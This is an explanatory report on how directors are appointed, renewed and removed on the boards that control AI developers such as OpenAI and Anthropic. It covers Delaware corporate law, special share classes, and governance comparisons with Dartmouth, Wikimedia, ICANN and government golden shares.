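# Appointing, Renewing and Removing Directors on the Boards That Control AI Developers

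## What a controlling board is and how directors get their seats

A board of directors is the group that holds final legal authority over a corporation. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board, and the board hires a chief executive to run the business. Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers choose directors differently because they want the company to serve a stated mission as well as its investors. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a trust elects a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

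A *mission body* is a foundation or trust that holds power over a company to protect its purpose. A *controlling board* is the board with the final say over an AI developer. It can be the company's own board, as at Anthropic, or the board of a body above the company, as at OpenAI. OpenAI has two boards, and whoever appoints the upper board also indirectly decides who sits on the lower one.

### What directors do and what they owe

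Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter requires every corporation's board to manage its business and affairs, or direct their management, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The *charter* (formally the certificate of incorporation) is the founding document a company files with the state, and it sets out the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. The bylaws contain the more routine rules.

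Boards set long-term plans and strategy, and they hire and fire the top executives. Shareholders vote on directors and some major transactions, but Open Casebook, an online law textbook, explains that they have no right to manage the business, even though people commonly think they run it.

In return for this authority, directors owe the corporation and its shareholders *fiduciary* duties, which are the duties of someone who looks after another's interests. *The Delaware Way*, an official guide from the State of Delaware, describes two. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and not for themselves. Directors would breach it by pushing through an unfair deal in which one of them has a stake, or by taking unreasonable steps to keep their seats. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide.

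Courts enforce both duties with restraint. If most of the directors have no conflict of interest, and they act carefully and in good faith, the "business judgment rule" keeps a judge from second-guessing their decision, even if it turns out badly. Directors generally breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, and a charter may excuse them from paying damages even then. The law therefore restrains self-dealing and recklessness, but it leaves boards wide discretion over decisions such as whether to release a risky AI model or replace a chief executive, so the outcome depends on who the directors are.

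The power to choose directors is the main way to control a company, because a shareholder, foundation or trust that cannot give the chief executive orders can pick the people who can, and replace them if they choose badly. At OpenAI, for example, the company's safety framework has the chief executive or a designated alternative decide whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anyone who wants that decision made differently has a strong interest in who appoints the chief executive.

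Besides its power to appoint directors, OpenAI's foundation has a safety committee with explicit authority to halt a release, under a memorandum with California's attorney general. But the committee's members are themselves directors of the foundation, so its membership still depends on how those directors got their seats.

### The ordinary chain of accountability

In a conventional company, shareholders elect directors, directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive and other managers hire everyone else. Each group is accountable to the one that chose it. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it listed three things that tie directors to shareholders by default: shareholders elect and remove them, shareholders can sue them for breach of duty, and companies often pay them in shares. All three encourage directors to serve shareholders' financial interests.

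OpenAI's board tested the middle link in November 2023. On November 17 the directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. Stokel-Walker takes the episode as a sign that formal oversight may be weaker than it looks. That seems right, although the directors did have the power to dismiss Altman and used it. They could not sustain the dismissal because the company needed the work and money of the people who opposed it, so legal rules about who may fire whom only partly decide such a dispute.

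### Corporations, nonprofits and trusts

The chain above depends on a company having shareholders and existing for their benefit. Mission-driven AI developers use legal forms in which one or both of these conditions fail.

A *nonprofit corporation* has a board but no shareholders. It may earn money, but it must spend any surplus on its purposes instead of paying it out to owners. Some nonprofits have *members*, people or bodies with a legal right to elect the board, much like shareholders in a company. Delaware applies its rules on company boards to these nonprofits, reading "members" for "stockholders". Other nonprofits have no members of this kind and instead have a *self-perpetuating board*, in which the sitting directors choose their own successors.

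A *public benefit corporation*, or PBC, is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders, but its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

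A *trust*, unlike a corporation, is an arrangement in which trustees hold property and must use it for someone else's benefit. The property can include voting shares in a company. Most trusts have named beneficiaries, but Anthropic's is a *purpose trust*, a less common kind whose trustees serve an aim instead. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain this structure in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. All three served as Anthropic's outside counsel on the design, so their account is expert but not independent.

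### How a seat fills and empties

People often use "nominate", "elect" and "appoint" loosely, but the differences determine who has power over a seat. To *nominate* is to put a name forward, and to *elect* is to choose by vote. To *appoint* is to fill a seat by the decision of one person or body, with no wider vote. The *appointer* is whoever has the legal right to fill a given seat, whether by election or appointment.

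When one holder has all the votes, electing a director amounts to appointing one. Anthropic's trust legally "elects" directors by voting a share, but no one else holds a share of that class, so it effectively appoints them. The power to nominate candidates can matter almost as much as the power to elect them when the field is contested or crowded, and just as much when voters are offered only one name per seat. Listed companies must normally leave nominations to a committee of independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt from this requirement because the trust controls a majority of its board seats, and that the company has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

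A *term* is the period a director serves before needing re-election. Under section 141(b), directors stay in office after their term ends until a successor takes over, unless they resign or someone removes them first. An appointer who does nothing therefore keeps the incumbent in place.

*Removal* ends a director's service early. By default, Delaware law lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove a director with or without cause (proof of wrongdoing), though exceptions apply to some kinds of board. If the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect a director, only holders of that class vote on removing that director without cause.

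A *vacancy*, or empty seat, can shift control of a board without any change to the rules. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four seats on Anthropic's seven-member board, resigned in May 2026. The trust had not replaced him by October 7, when the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, based on the charter then in force. Three directors held the trust's other seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, and a class of investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie, so the trust's directors could no longer outvote the other three while the seat stayed empty.

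### The gap when the beneficiaries cannot vote

Directors of a conventional company answer to its shareholders. According to the law firm Cooley's note *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC* (2026), they may weigh other groups' interests only so far as doing so helps shareholders financially. (Anthropic's 2023 post was more cautious and called the question a subject of rich debate.) Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), however, may turn down profit for the public benefit, and their balancing duty requires them to consider that benefit.

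But PBC status does not let the public enforce directors' duties. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The threshold is $2 million for Anthropic, which is listed, and 2 percent for OpenAI's operating company, which is still private. OpenAI's *Our structure* values a 26 percent stake at about $130 billion at the time of the October 2025 restructuring, so a 2 percent stake was then worth about $10 billion.

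The first Delaware decision on PBC directors' duties came on July 29, 2026, thirteen years after the state created the form. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) summarize the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A private PBC needed money, and a committee of its directors negotiated a financing that could raise two existing investors' holdings from about 25 percent of the stock to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued. In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that PBC directors must instead balance all three interests, and it dismissed the claims. A PBC director meets the standard if the decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it.

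That ruling protects directors who put the public benefit ahead of the share price. The same lenient test would also protect directors who gave the benefit very little weight, provided that they were informed and had no conflict of interest. The complaint in this first case was mainly about shareholders' money, and nobody was in court on behalf of the public benefit.

Anthropic said it went beyond public benefit corporation (PBC) status because that form permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them answer to the public. A mission body holds the power to choose directors in place of the mission's beneficiaries, who have no practical way to use that power themselves.

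### The two main arrangements

Since October 28, 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Both have the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) benefits all of humanity. The Foundation appoints every OpenAI Group director and can replace them at any time. These powers come from special voting rights, not from its stake, which was about a quarter of the company at the restructuring. The Foundation's own board is self-perpetuating, and many of its directors also sit on the OpenAI Group board. Bret Taylor chairs both. However, the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, reads the terms as giving the Foundation the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors but not the sole right to remove them.

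Anthropic's mission body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and its shareholders each elect some of the directors. The Trust generally elects and removes a majority, four of the seven, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), and to Stokel-Walker's count. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Investors who bought shares in the November 2026 offering have one vote per share, but they generally cannot affect the election of directors, according to a warning in the filing noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trustees hold no Anthropic stock and choose their own successors.

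### What any design has to settle

Both companies, and anyone who sets up a similar board, have to answer the same questions:

1. Who appoints each director? It could be investors, founders, a mission body, the sitting directors or some mixture.
2. For how long? A short term gives the appointer frequent chances to think again, and gives the director frequent reasons to please the appointer.
3. Who can remove a director, and on what grounds?
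4. Who can change the answers to the first three? Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.
5. Who watches the appointer? A mission body stands in for people who cannot vote, and those people cannot vote the mission body out either. In the 2023 version of Anthropic's trust, as Morley and colleagues describe it, the parties with authority to enforce the trust were the company itself and groups of its long-standing shareholders.

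## Choosing who appoints the directors

A nonprofit has no shareholders to choose its directors, so its founders have to decide who will. Founders who put a mission body above a company face the same choice. In either case, they can give this power to the sitting directors, voting members, outside trustees, employees, a government, the holders of certain offices, or themselves.

### Organizations without owners

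Hansmann (1981), in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, traces the need to choose who appoints a nonprofit's directors to the *nondistribution constraint*, the ban on paying profits to the people in control. A share of stock combines a vote with a claim on profits, so a nonprofit cannot issue shares. American nonprofit statutes typically let founders give the power to appoint directors to members, to the existing directors, or to other named people or organizations.

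Hansmann thinks the constraint is also the reason people trust nonprofits. Suppose a donor pays ten dollars to send a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa. The donor cannot easily check that the milk arrived, so the owners of a for-profit supplier could send less and keep the difference. A charity's managers are allowed only reasonable pay, so they have less to gain from cheating. Hansmann calls buyers' inability to police what they have paid for *contract failure*.

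Directors who cannot keep the surplus for themselves can still be lazy, defer to the chief executive or pursue a version of the mission that nobody else shares. Economists call the losses from such behavior, plus the expense of guarding against it, *agency costs*. Shareholders have a financial reason to monitor a company's directors, but a charity's donors often cannot see the results of its work, and the people it helps usually have no vote.

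Some scholars of company law favor less shareholder oversight of directors, arguing that shareholders are uninformed, disagree among themselves and push directors to sacrifice a company's long-term health to its share price. Dent (2014) uses nonprofits to test this view, known as "director primacy". Nonprofit boards have no shareholders and effectively choose their own successors, so if the view is right, they should be models of wise, long-term management. The same test applies to a foundation that controls an AI developer.

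Voting members could do some of the monitoring that shareholders do in a company. They are optional in most states, as Brakman Reiser explains in *Dismembering Civil Society*, and founders may leave them out if they find democracy impractical. *Members as Monitors*, a survey of the law in 51 US jurisdictions, argues that public charities should have members too. The statutes offer a flexible range of rights that can give members information and influence. The survey is more cautious about whether members have an incentive to use these rights. That caution is justified, because members earn no dividend for monitoring.

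It is also unclear who the members of a mission body should be. Hansmann calls a nonprofit *mutual* if its donors or customers control it and *entrepreneurial* if they do not. Country clubs and the citizens' lobby Common Cause are mutual, while most hospitals and the Salvation Army are entrepreneurial. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a reply to Hansmann, argues that donors and customers have different needs and that the law should treat nonprofits that serve donors differently from those that serve customers. AI developers fit neither account well. Most of the people OpenAI is meant to benefit have neither donated to it nor bought anything from it. Any electorate small enough to organize would be a stand-in for the real beneficiaries.

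### Eight possible appointers

The table compares the main candidates. Its entries are tendencies, and a well-designed board can offset some of them.

| Appointer | Knowledge and motive | Who can discipline it | Typical capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting directors | Know the organization and the board's gaps; want colleagues they can work with | Few people inside; courts or an attorney general for serious breaches | Directors choose people like themselves, or people the chief executive suggests |
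| Members | Know the service they use or fund; care about it to varying degrees | Other members, by outvoting them | A small organized group wins on low turnout, or the board controls the ballot |
| Outside trust | Trustees can be experts with no money at stake; rely on the company for information | Fellow trustees, and whoever may enforce or amend the trust | Founders choose the first trustees, who choose similar successors |
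| Shareholders | Follow the finances; want returns | Their own losses, if they choose badly | A large holder, or founders with extra votes, outvotes the rest |
| Founders | Know the original purpose; often have most of their wealth in the company | Hardly anyone, while they hold the votes | Their interests change as the company grows |
| Employees | See the daily work, including safety problems; want secure jobs and valuable shares | Managers, who can dismiss them | Managers apply pressure, or share wealth comes first |
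| Government | Can claim a public mandate; may lack technical knowledge | Voters and courts, in a democracy | Party politics or industry lobbying decides the choice |
| Office-holders, who sit by virtue of a post | Bring the expertise of the post; owe loyalty to another institution | Whoever fills the post | Whoever controls the post controls the seat |

Independent appointers often know less about the company than sitting directors do. Anthropic's trustees depend on the company for information. Under the 2023 terms that Morley and colleagues describe, the trustees could request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. Sitting directors, however, may be too close to the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI Foundation directors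 who also sit on the company's board find the prospect of profit hard to ignore.

Many organizations divide the seats among several appointers. Cornell University's board was an extreme example in 2010, according to The Dartmouth's *College Board set apart from peers* (2010). Of its 64 trustees, four sat because of their office, the state governor appointed three, and one was a descendant of the founder, Ezra Cornell. Alumni elected eight, faculty and students two each, and staff one. The board chose the other 43, so sitting trustees still filled about two thirds of the seats.

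A minority seat can still be useful. Robert Gottlieb, a student trustee at Cornell in 1970, recalled that students made the board take positions on subjects it would rather have ignored. Cornell later cut the number of student seats from four to two.

### Alumni trustees at Dartmouth

At Dartmouth College, alumni chose half of the trustees who did not hold their seats by virtue of another office, until trustees chosen by the board outnumbered those chosen by alumni. Under the college's 1769 charter, twelve trustees filled vacancies themselves. According to the New Hampshire Supreme Court in *B.V. Brooks & a. v. Trustees of Dartmouth College* (2011), the board and the Association of Alumni each approved a new method in 1891. Alumni and the board would each nominate five trustees, and the college president and the state governor would hold the other two seats. Nobody signed a written agreement.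 The board expanded in 1961 and 2003, but kept equal numbers of alumni-nominated and board-nominated trustees, and by 2007 each group had eight seats.

Alumni then elected four candidates in a row who had reached the ballot by petition and campaigned against the administration. In September 2007 the board expanded from 18 trustees to 26, adding eight seats that it would fill itself. The alumni trustees' share of the board, excluding the president and governor, fell from half to a third.

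The board gave two reasons in a statement that appears in The New York Sun's *Dartmouth Guts Power of Competitively Elected Trustees*: it was much smaller than its peers' boards, and the college needed trustees with particular talents, which elections do not guarantee. ACTA, the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, pointed to the four petition victories and to an alumni vote that had strongly rejected similar changes. The board was small, but it had grown twice before without ending parity, so size alone cannot explain the decision.

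The association sued to enforce the 1891 arrangement. While the case was pending, the same alumni electorate that had chosen the critics elected new association leaders who had promised to drop the fight for parity. They won 60 percent of the vote on a record turnout of 38 percent, according to Dartmouth College's *Superior Court Grants Dartmouth’s Request for Summary Judgment in Governance Lawsuit* (2010). The new leaders settled the case on terms that barred the association from suing again. Seven alumni brought their own suit and lost in 2011, largely because the association's decision bound its members.

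In April 2009 the board declined to re-elect Todd Zywicki, one of the four petition trustees, for a second term. The Dartmouth describes reviews for re-election as previously routine. The board could refuse him because alumni only nominated their trustees and the board formally elected them. Alumni therefore could not stop the board from adding seats or make it keep the people they had chosen.

### Community seats at Wikimedia

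The votes for community seats at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, are only advisory. A full board has 16 seats: eight for community trustees, seven for people the board chooses for their expertise, and one for the founder, Jimmy Wales. In October 2025 the board had 12 members, six from the community and five chosen by the board, according to *The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025).

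Until 2020 the foundation's bylaws provided for community voting and required community trustees to hold a majority of the seats, not counting Wales's. That December the board replaced the voting requirement with a vaguer "nomination process". It kept the majority requirement, but only for when the board itself appoints another trustee. Wales had said he would support only a version that explicitly included voting, but the board approved the change unanimously.

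Votes continued, and the board generally left the list of candidates alone until 2025. Seventeen people applied for two seats that year. Twelve were eligible, and Wikimedia's affiliates, the independent groups that support its projects, cut the list to six. On October 3, five days before voting was due to start, the board removed two of the six. The Wikimedia Foundation (2025) said that vetting people before the vote ensured that the board could seat whoever won. One of the two removed candidates said the board had cited his lack of experience in community decision-making. A veteran Wikipedian found this baffling because the candidate had been editing for more than 15 years.

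Over 200 people and 20 organizations signed petitions supporting one or both candidates, and many signers promised to boycott the vote. Turnout was still roughly the same as in earlier years. Two of the four remaining candidates won, and The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that the board would appoint them in December.

In July 2026 the board proposed restricting who could stand as a candidate and invited comments on the draft. According to *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026), candidates would need two years' recent experience in at least one listed role, such as a seat on the board of a sizeable organization or on a Wikimedia project's arbitration committee. This would exclude ordinary editors who had never held such a role.

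Some vetting is reasonable, because a trustee has legal duties and a popular candidate may be unfit to carry them out. But at Wikimedia the sitting trustees both set the criteria and judge the candidates, including those who criticize them. James Heilman, a former trustee, suggested handing oversight of eligibility to an independent group of elected community members, who would see the confidential information after signing non-disclosure agreements. Candidates would still be vetted, but no longer by the trustees, who have the most to lose if a critic is elected.

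### ICANN's move from elections to a nominating committee

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, once let internet users around the world elect some of its directors. ICANN had hoped for at least 5,000 voters and received more than 158,000 applications (ICANN, 2000). About 76,500 people completed their registration and 34,035 voted, choosing one director for each of five regions. The number of voters ranged from 130 in Africa to 17,745 in Asia and the Pacific. North America's 3,449 voters elected Karl Auerbach, a persistent critic of ICANN who later sued it for access to its financial records.

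The new directors replaced only five of ICANN's nine original at-large directors. The nine had voted to extend the terms of the other four, according to Internet News' *Four ICANN Directors Called "Boardsquatters"*.

In February 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, called the elections fatally flawed. He argued in ICANN's *President's Report* (2002) that a few thousand self-selected voters could not speak for the public and that special interests could capture the result. He proposed a board of 15 trustees, with five chosen by governments because they had a better claim to represent the public interest. A nominating committee would choose another five, and the last five would sit by virtue of their posts. In March the board rejected even the scaled-back elections that its study committee had recommended, according to *ICANN has voted to eliminate public elections*, a summary circulated by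 McCullagh (2002).

Lynn's plan met two main objections. Many people disliked letting governments fill board seats. Others called the nominating committee a closed circle, because it would consist of three directors and four people chosen by the board. A working paper from ICANN (2002) conceded some of this. It set the government seats aside as impractical for the time being, and suggested that outside groups such as domain registries, business users and consumer organizations send delegates to the committee, who would bring their group's knowledge but choose directors for the common good. The board adopted a blueprint for reform that June, as ICANN's *Evolution and Reform* (2002) records, and the reform eliminated the five publicly elected seats.

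ICANNWiki's *ICANN Board* lists ICANN's 16 current voting directors by who appoints them. The nominating committee chooses eight. The bodies responsible for internet addresses, country domains and generic domains choose two each, the community of individual users chooses one, and the president holds the last seat. The committee has 15 voting delegates, and ICANN's *Getting to Know NomCom* (2021) says that they do not act for the groups that appointed them. Individual users used to choose five of 19 directors by public vote and now choose one of 16 through an internal procedure.

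These groups later gained a strong legal position. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* explains that since October 2016 a body called the Empowered Community has formally appointed every director except the president, acting on nominations from the groups that hold the seats. The body can also remove individual directors or recall the whole board apart from the president. According to ICANN's *Empowered Community*, it can reject ordinary changes to the bylaws, and fundamental changes need its approval. ICANN's appointers can therefore block a change to the rules, which the electors at Dartmouth and Wikimedia could not do.

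The Empowered Community is a *designator*, which California law distinguishes from a member. Section 5056 of the state's Corporations Code, reproduced on Auerbach's campaign page *At-Large Candidate for the ICANN Board*, defines a member as anyone whom the articles or bylaws entitle to vote for directors. Members also gain several other legal rights. A designator can select directors without becoming a member, according to BTW Media's *Sixteen voting directors and the scale of global claims*. Founders who want outsiders to appoint directors, but do not want a full membership, can therefore use a designator, provided that they write any further powers into the bylaws, as ICANN did.

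### Public, employee and expert appointers at AI developers

McDonnell (2018) proposes that companies with both investors and a public mission, which now include OpenAI Group and Anthropic, let people other than shareholders vote. These people could vote directly on some questions or elect representatives who take part in decisions, and each company could adapt the arrangement to its circumstances. McDonnell also wants the law to do more than permit such arrangements, because society benefits when companies serve the interests of non-shareholders well.

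Employees would be the easiest group at an AI developer to give a vote on directors. The company already has a list of them, and they may know when managers have rushed a safety test. But employees who own shares profit from a high valuation. Employees may also side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, so a board with an employee-elected majority might protect management. One or two employee seats would carry much less of that risk and still give the other directors a source of information besides the chief executive.

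Lynn's objection to self-selected voters would also apply to a worldwide public vote, and well-funded campaigns could sign up thousands of supporters. Lynn's solution was to let governments choose some directors. But a government may both regulate an AI developer and buy from it, and could use its directors to press for favors. Lynn would have reduced the conflict of interest by barring government employees with policymaking duties from these seats, though a government would still choose the directors.

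Anthropic has already tried expert appointers. Its designers describe the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which in Frazier's view could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. A committee like ICANN's would spread that risk across more people. Universities, consumer groups and safety researchers could each send a delegate, and no single delegate could decide who joins the board. The company would have to let someone else decide which groups take part, because otherwise it could fill the committee with its friends.

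## Creating a share that carries the right to appoint directors

Once founders have chosen an appointer, they have to give it a legal right to appoint directors that investors and managers cannot easily take away. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this with a special class of stock. The OpenAI Foundation holds OpenAI Class N stock, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share.

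### Writing the share into the charter

Suppose founders want a foundation to choose three of a company's five directors, and investors to choose the other two. Section 151 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a company issue several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, if the charter sets out what each class can do. The founders' lawyers would add a new class to the charter, authorize one share of it and issue that share to the foundation.

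They would then give the share the right to elect directors. Under section 141(d) of the Delaware Code, a charter may let the holders of any class of stock elect one or more directors. It may also give those directors longer or shorter terms, and more or fewer votes, than other directors. In the example, the foundation would elect three directors by itself. These directors would still owe their duties to the company, so the foundation could choose and replace them but not give them orders.

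The right can also start later, because section 151 allows a class's voting powers to depend on outside events if the charter clearly states how those events affect them. Anthropic phased in its trust's power this way. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as Morley and colleagues describe. Under the version of the charter discussed in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust would gain the power to elect a third director on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and the trust gained its third seat in November 2024.

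If a director resigns or dies before the end of a term, section 223 of the Delaware Code by default lets the remaining directors elected by the same class fill the seat. This stops the investors' directors from filling the foundation's seat, but it also lets the foundation's directors pick a colleague without asking the foundation. A charter can reserve the choice for the holder of the share, and a mission body that wants to keep control of its seats should insist on this.

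The charter also determines whether a class receives dividends, or anything if the company dissolves, so the lawyers can remove both rights. A holder with no claim on profits has less reason to prefer directors who maximize them, and investors give up no money. In 2023 the Class T shares still had a very small financial claim, according to Morley and colleagues. But a share without these rights brings in no income, so the holder needs another source of money for staff and advice.

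Finally, the charter has to limit transfers. If the foundation could sell the share freely, a buyer could gain the power to appoint a majority of the board without buying the company. Section 202 of the same law allows restrictions on transfer, and a charter can also make the share lose its vote if it is transferred. The definition of "transfer" needs care, because a holder can keep the share and still promise someone else its vote. The company should not keep a right to buy back the share, though Section 151 permits one, because directors facing removal could use it to protect their seats.

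### A right in the charter and a right in a contract

Founders could instead put the foundation's rights in a contract with the company. The investment bank Moelis & Company signed such a contract with its founder, Ken Moelis, when it went public in 2014. The contract let him select a majority of the board, according to Justia's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. The board also needed his written consent for 18 categories of action, including issuing stock and declaring dividends, as Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Common Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) explains.

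After a pension fund that owned shares sued, the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the consent rights in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024). A private agreement had created those rights, and only Delaware's corporation statute or the company's charter can limit a board's power to manage the company.

The court let Moelis keep the right to name board candidates and let the company promise to put them on the ballot and make reasonable efforts to get them elected. But it ruled that the company could not bind its board to recommend those candidates, fill a vacancy with Moelis's choice or stay below a fixed size. The law firm Goodwin, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights* (2024), pointed out that most or all of the invalid terms would have been valid in the charter.

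Private equity firms and other controlling shareholders commonly used agreements like this one. The court acknowledged this but wrote that "[w]hen market practice meets a statute, the statute prevails," as quoted in Cadwalader's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*. Delaware's legislators responded by changing the statute. The Delaware State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 313* (2024), released three months after the ruling, became section 122(18). In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Moelis & Company because the pension fund had sued too late.

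Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code lets a company agree with current or prospective stockholders to restrict its own actions or to seek someone's consent before acting, in return for whatever its board considers sufficient. But nobody can enforce a term against the company if it conflicts with the charter, or if it would be illegal even in a charter. So if the charter gives a foundation three seats, an investor cannot enforce the company's promise of one of those seats.

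A mission body's main power is less secure in a contract than in the charter. The company can promise to nominate the foundation's candidates, but the shareholders still vote. Section 218 allows shareholders to agree with each other to vote for those candidates, but such an agreement does not bind an investor who never signed it. The charter does bind people who later buy shares on the stock market.

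Contracts are also harder to inspect than charters. The State of Delaware gave a copy of Anthropic's charter to AI Lab Watch, which has no connection to the company. A shareholder who wants to see a section 122(18) agreement must request it and show a proper purpose, and the general public has no such right. Goodwin suggested a compromise in which the charter refers to the agreement, giving it the charter's authority but leaving it easier to amend. Easier amendment is a risk for a mission body unless amendments require its consent.

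### OpenAI Class N stock

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main terms of OpenAI Class N stock. While the Foundation holds the stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The board can also remove them, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole".

The stock includes vetoes as well. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval to:

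1. amend its corporate governance guidelines;
2. amend the article of its charter that states the mission;
3. sell the company or its material assets, or agree to do so;
4. issue more OpenAI Class N shares;
5. issue or create other stock with a vote on directors, with an exception for Class B stock;
6. change its charter or bylaws, by merger or otherwise, in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of OpenAI Class N stock.

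Most items on the list protect the power to appoint directors. Without the fourth and fifth, for example, OpenAI Group could leave the Foundation's stock unchanged but issue enough new voting shares to outvote the Foundation.

OpenAI Group may authorize more Class B stock, or issue it in an acquisition, without the Foundation's approval. This exception to the rule about stock "entitled to vote on the election of directors" is puzzling. It seems to make sense only if Class B stock has, or could have, such a vote, yet the Foundation alone appoints the directors. The exception and the missing "sole" might be connected if Class B holders have some part in removing directors, but the memorandum does not make this clear.

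Because the sixth item depends on the word "disproportionately", an amendment that weakened every class equally might not need approval under it. The Foundation could still replace the directors who proposed such an amendment, as long as it did so before the change took effect.

### Anthropic's Class T share

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus filed on November 2, describes a narrower share. It carries the power to elect and remove the trust's directors, whom the filing calls Class T directors, but no vote on general shareholder matters and no economic rights. Lichtenberg reports that the share has no expiration date.

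The trust held 1,000 Class T shares until the company combined them into one on September 17, 2026. The trust's power stayed the same because it already held the whole class, but a single share is harder to divide among several holders.

The Foundation must approve certain actions by OpenAI Group, whereas Anthropic's trust mainly receives advance notice. Under the charter that AI Lab Watch obtained, Anthropic had to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying 50 percent or more of the total votes. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a 2 percent threshold. According to loops, the charter in force in October 2026 also required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable AI model.

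A warning helps only if the trust's directors can act on it. They have to learn of the plan, agree that it is bad and vote it down within days, whereas the OpenAI Foundation can stop a listed transaction by doing nothing. But the Foundation's list is fixed, while a majority of directors can vote on any subject that comes before the board. The trust's arrangement may therefore adapt better to unforeseen problems, if the trust has chosen directors who will object.

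The Class T share can become ordinary common stock only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes, loops found. The effect of a separate contract, the Voting Agreement, is less certain. The charter mentions it and exempts the trust's entry into it from the definition of a transfer, but the agreement was not public in October. loops noted that it might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways, which an outsider could not rule out from the charter alone.

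### Golden shares that veto and golden shares that appoint

Governments used similar shares long before AI companies did. A *golden share* has little or no economic value but carries a special power, usually a veto. The British government created many in the 1980s, when it sold state-owned companies to the public. It typically kept one share with a face value of £1. BAA, which ran London's main airports, needed the government's consent to dispose of certain airports, and its rules stopped any other shareholder from holding more than 15 percent of the votes. At British Telecom, the government could also appoint two directors.

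The European Court of Justice ruled against the BAA share in 2003, in *Commission v United Kingdom*. Britain argued that the share was an ordinary device of private company law. The court held that it restricted the free movement of capital because it could discourage investors from other European Union countries. A year earlier, the court had accepted Belgian golden shares in two energy companies. Those shares let ministers object to a company's decision only after it was made, within strict deadlines, and only to protect energy supplies. The companies could challenge objections in court.

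In 2007 the court also ruled against a German law that let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each appoint two people to Volkswagen's supervisory board, which oversees its managers. These cases concern powers that governments reserve for themselves, so they do not stop private founders from giving a similar share to a foundation. But an EU country that wanted a golden share in an AI developer would have to justify it, and the Belgian case suggests that narrow, reviewable powers have the best chance of being upheld.

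The United States government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of the company. The share lets the president veto moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad, cutting promised investment and some other decisions. It also lets the government appoint one independent director. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after the administration objected. The veto gave the government leverage that a single director could not have provided.

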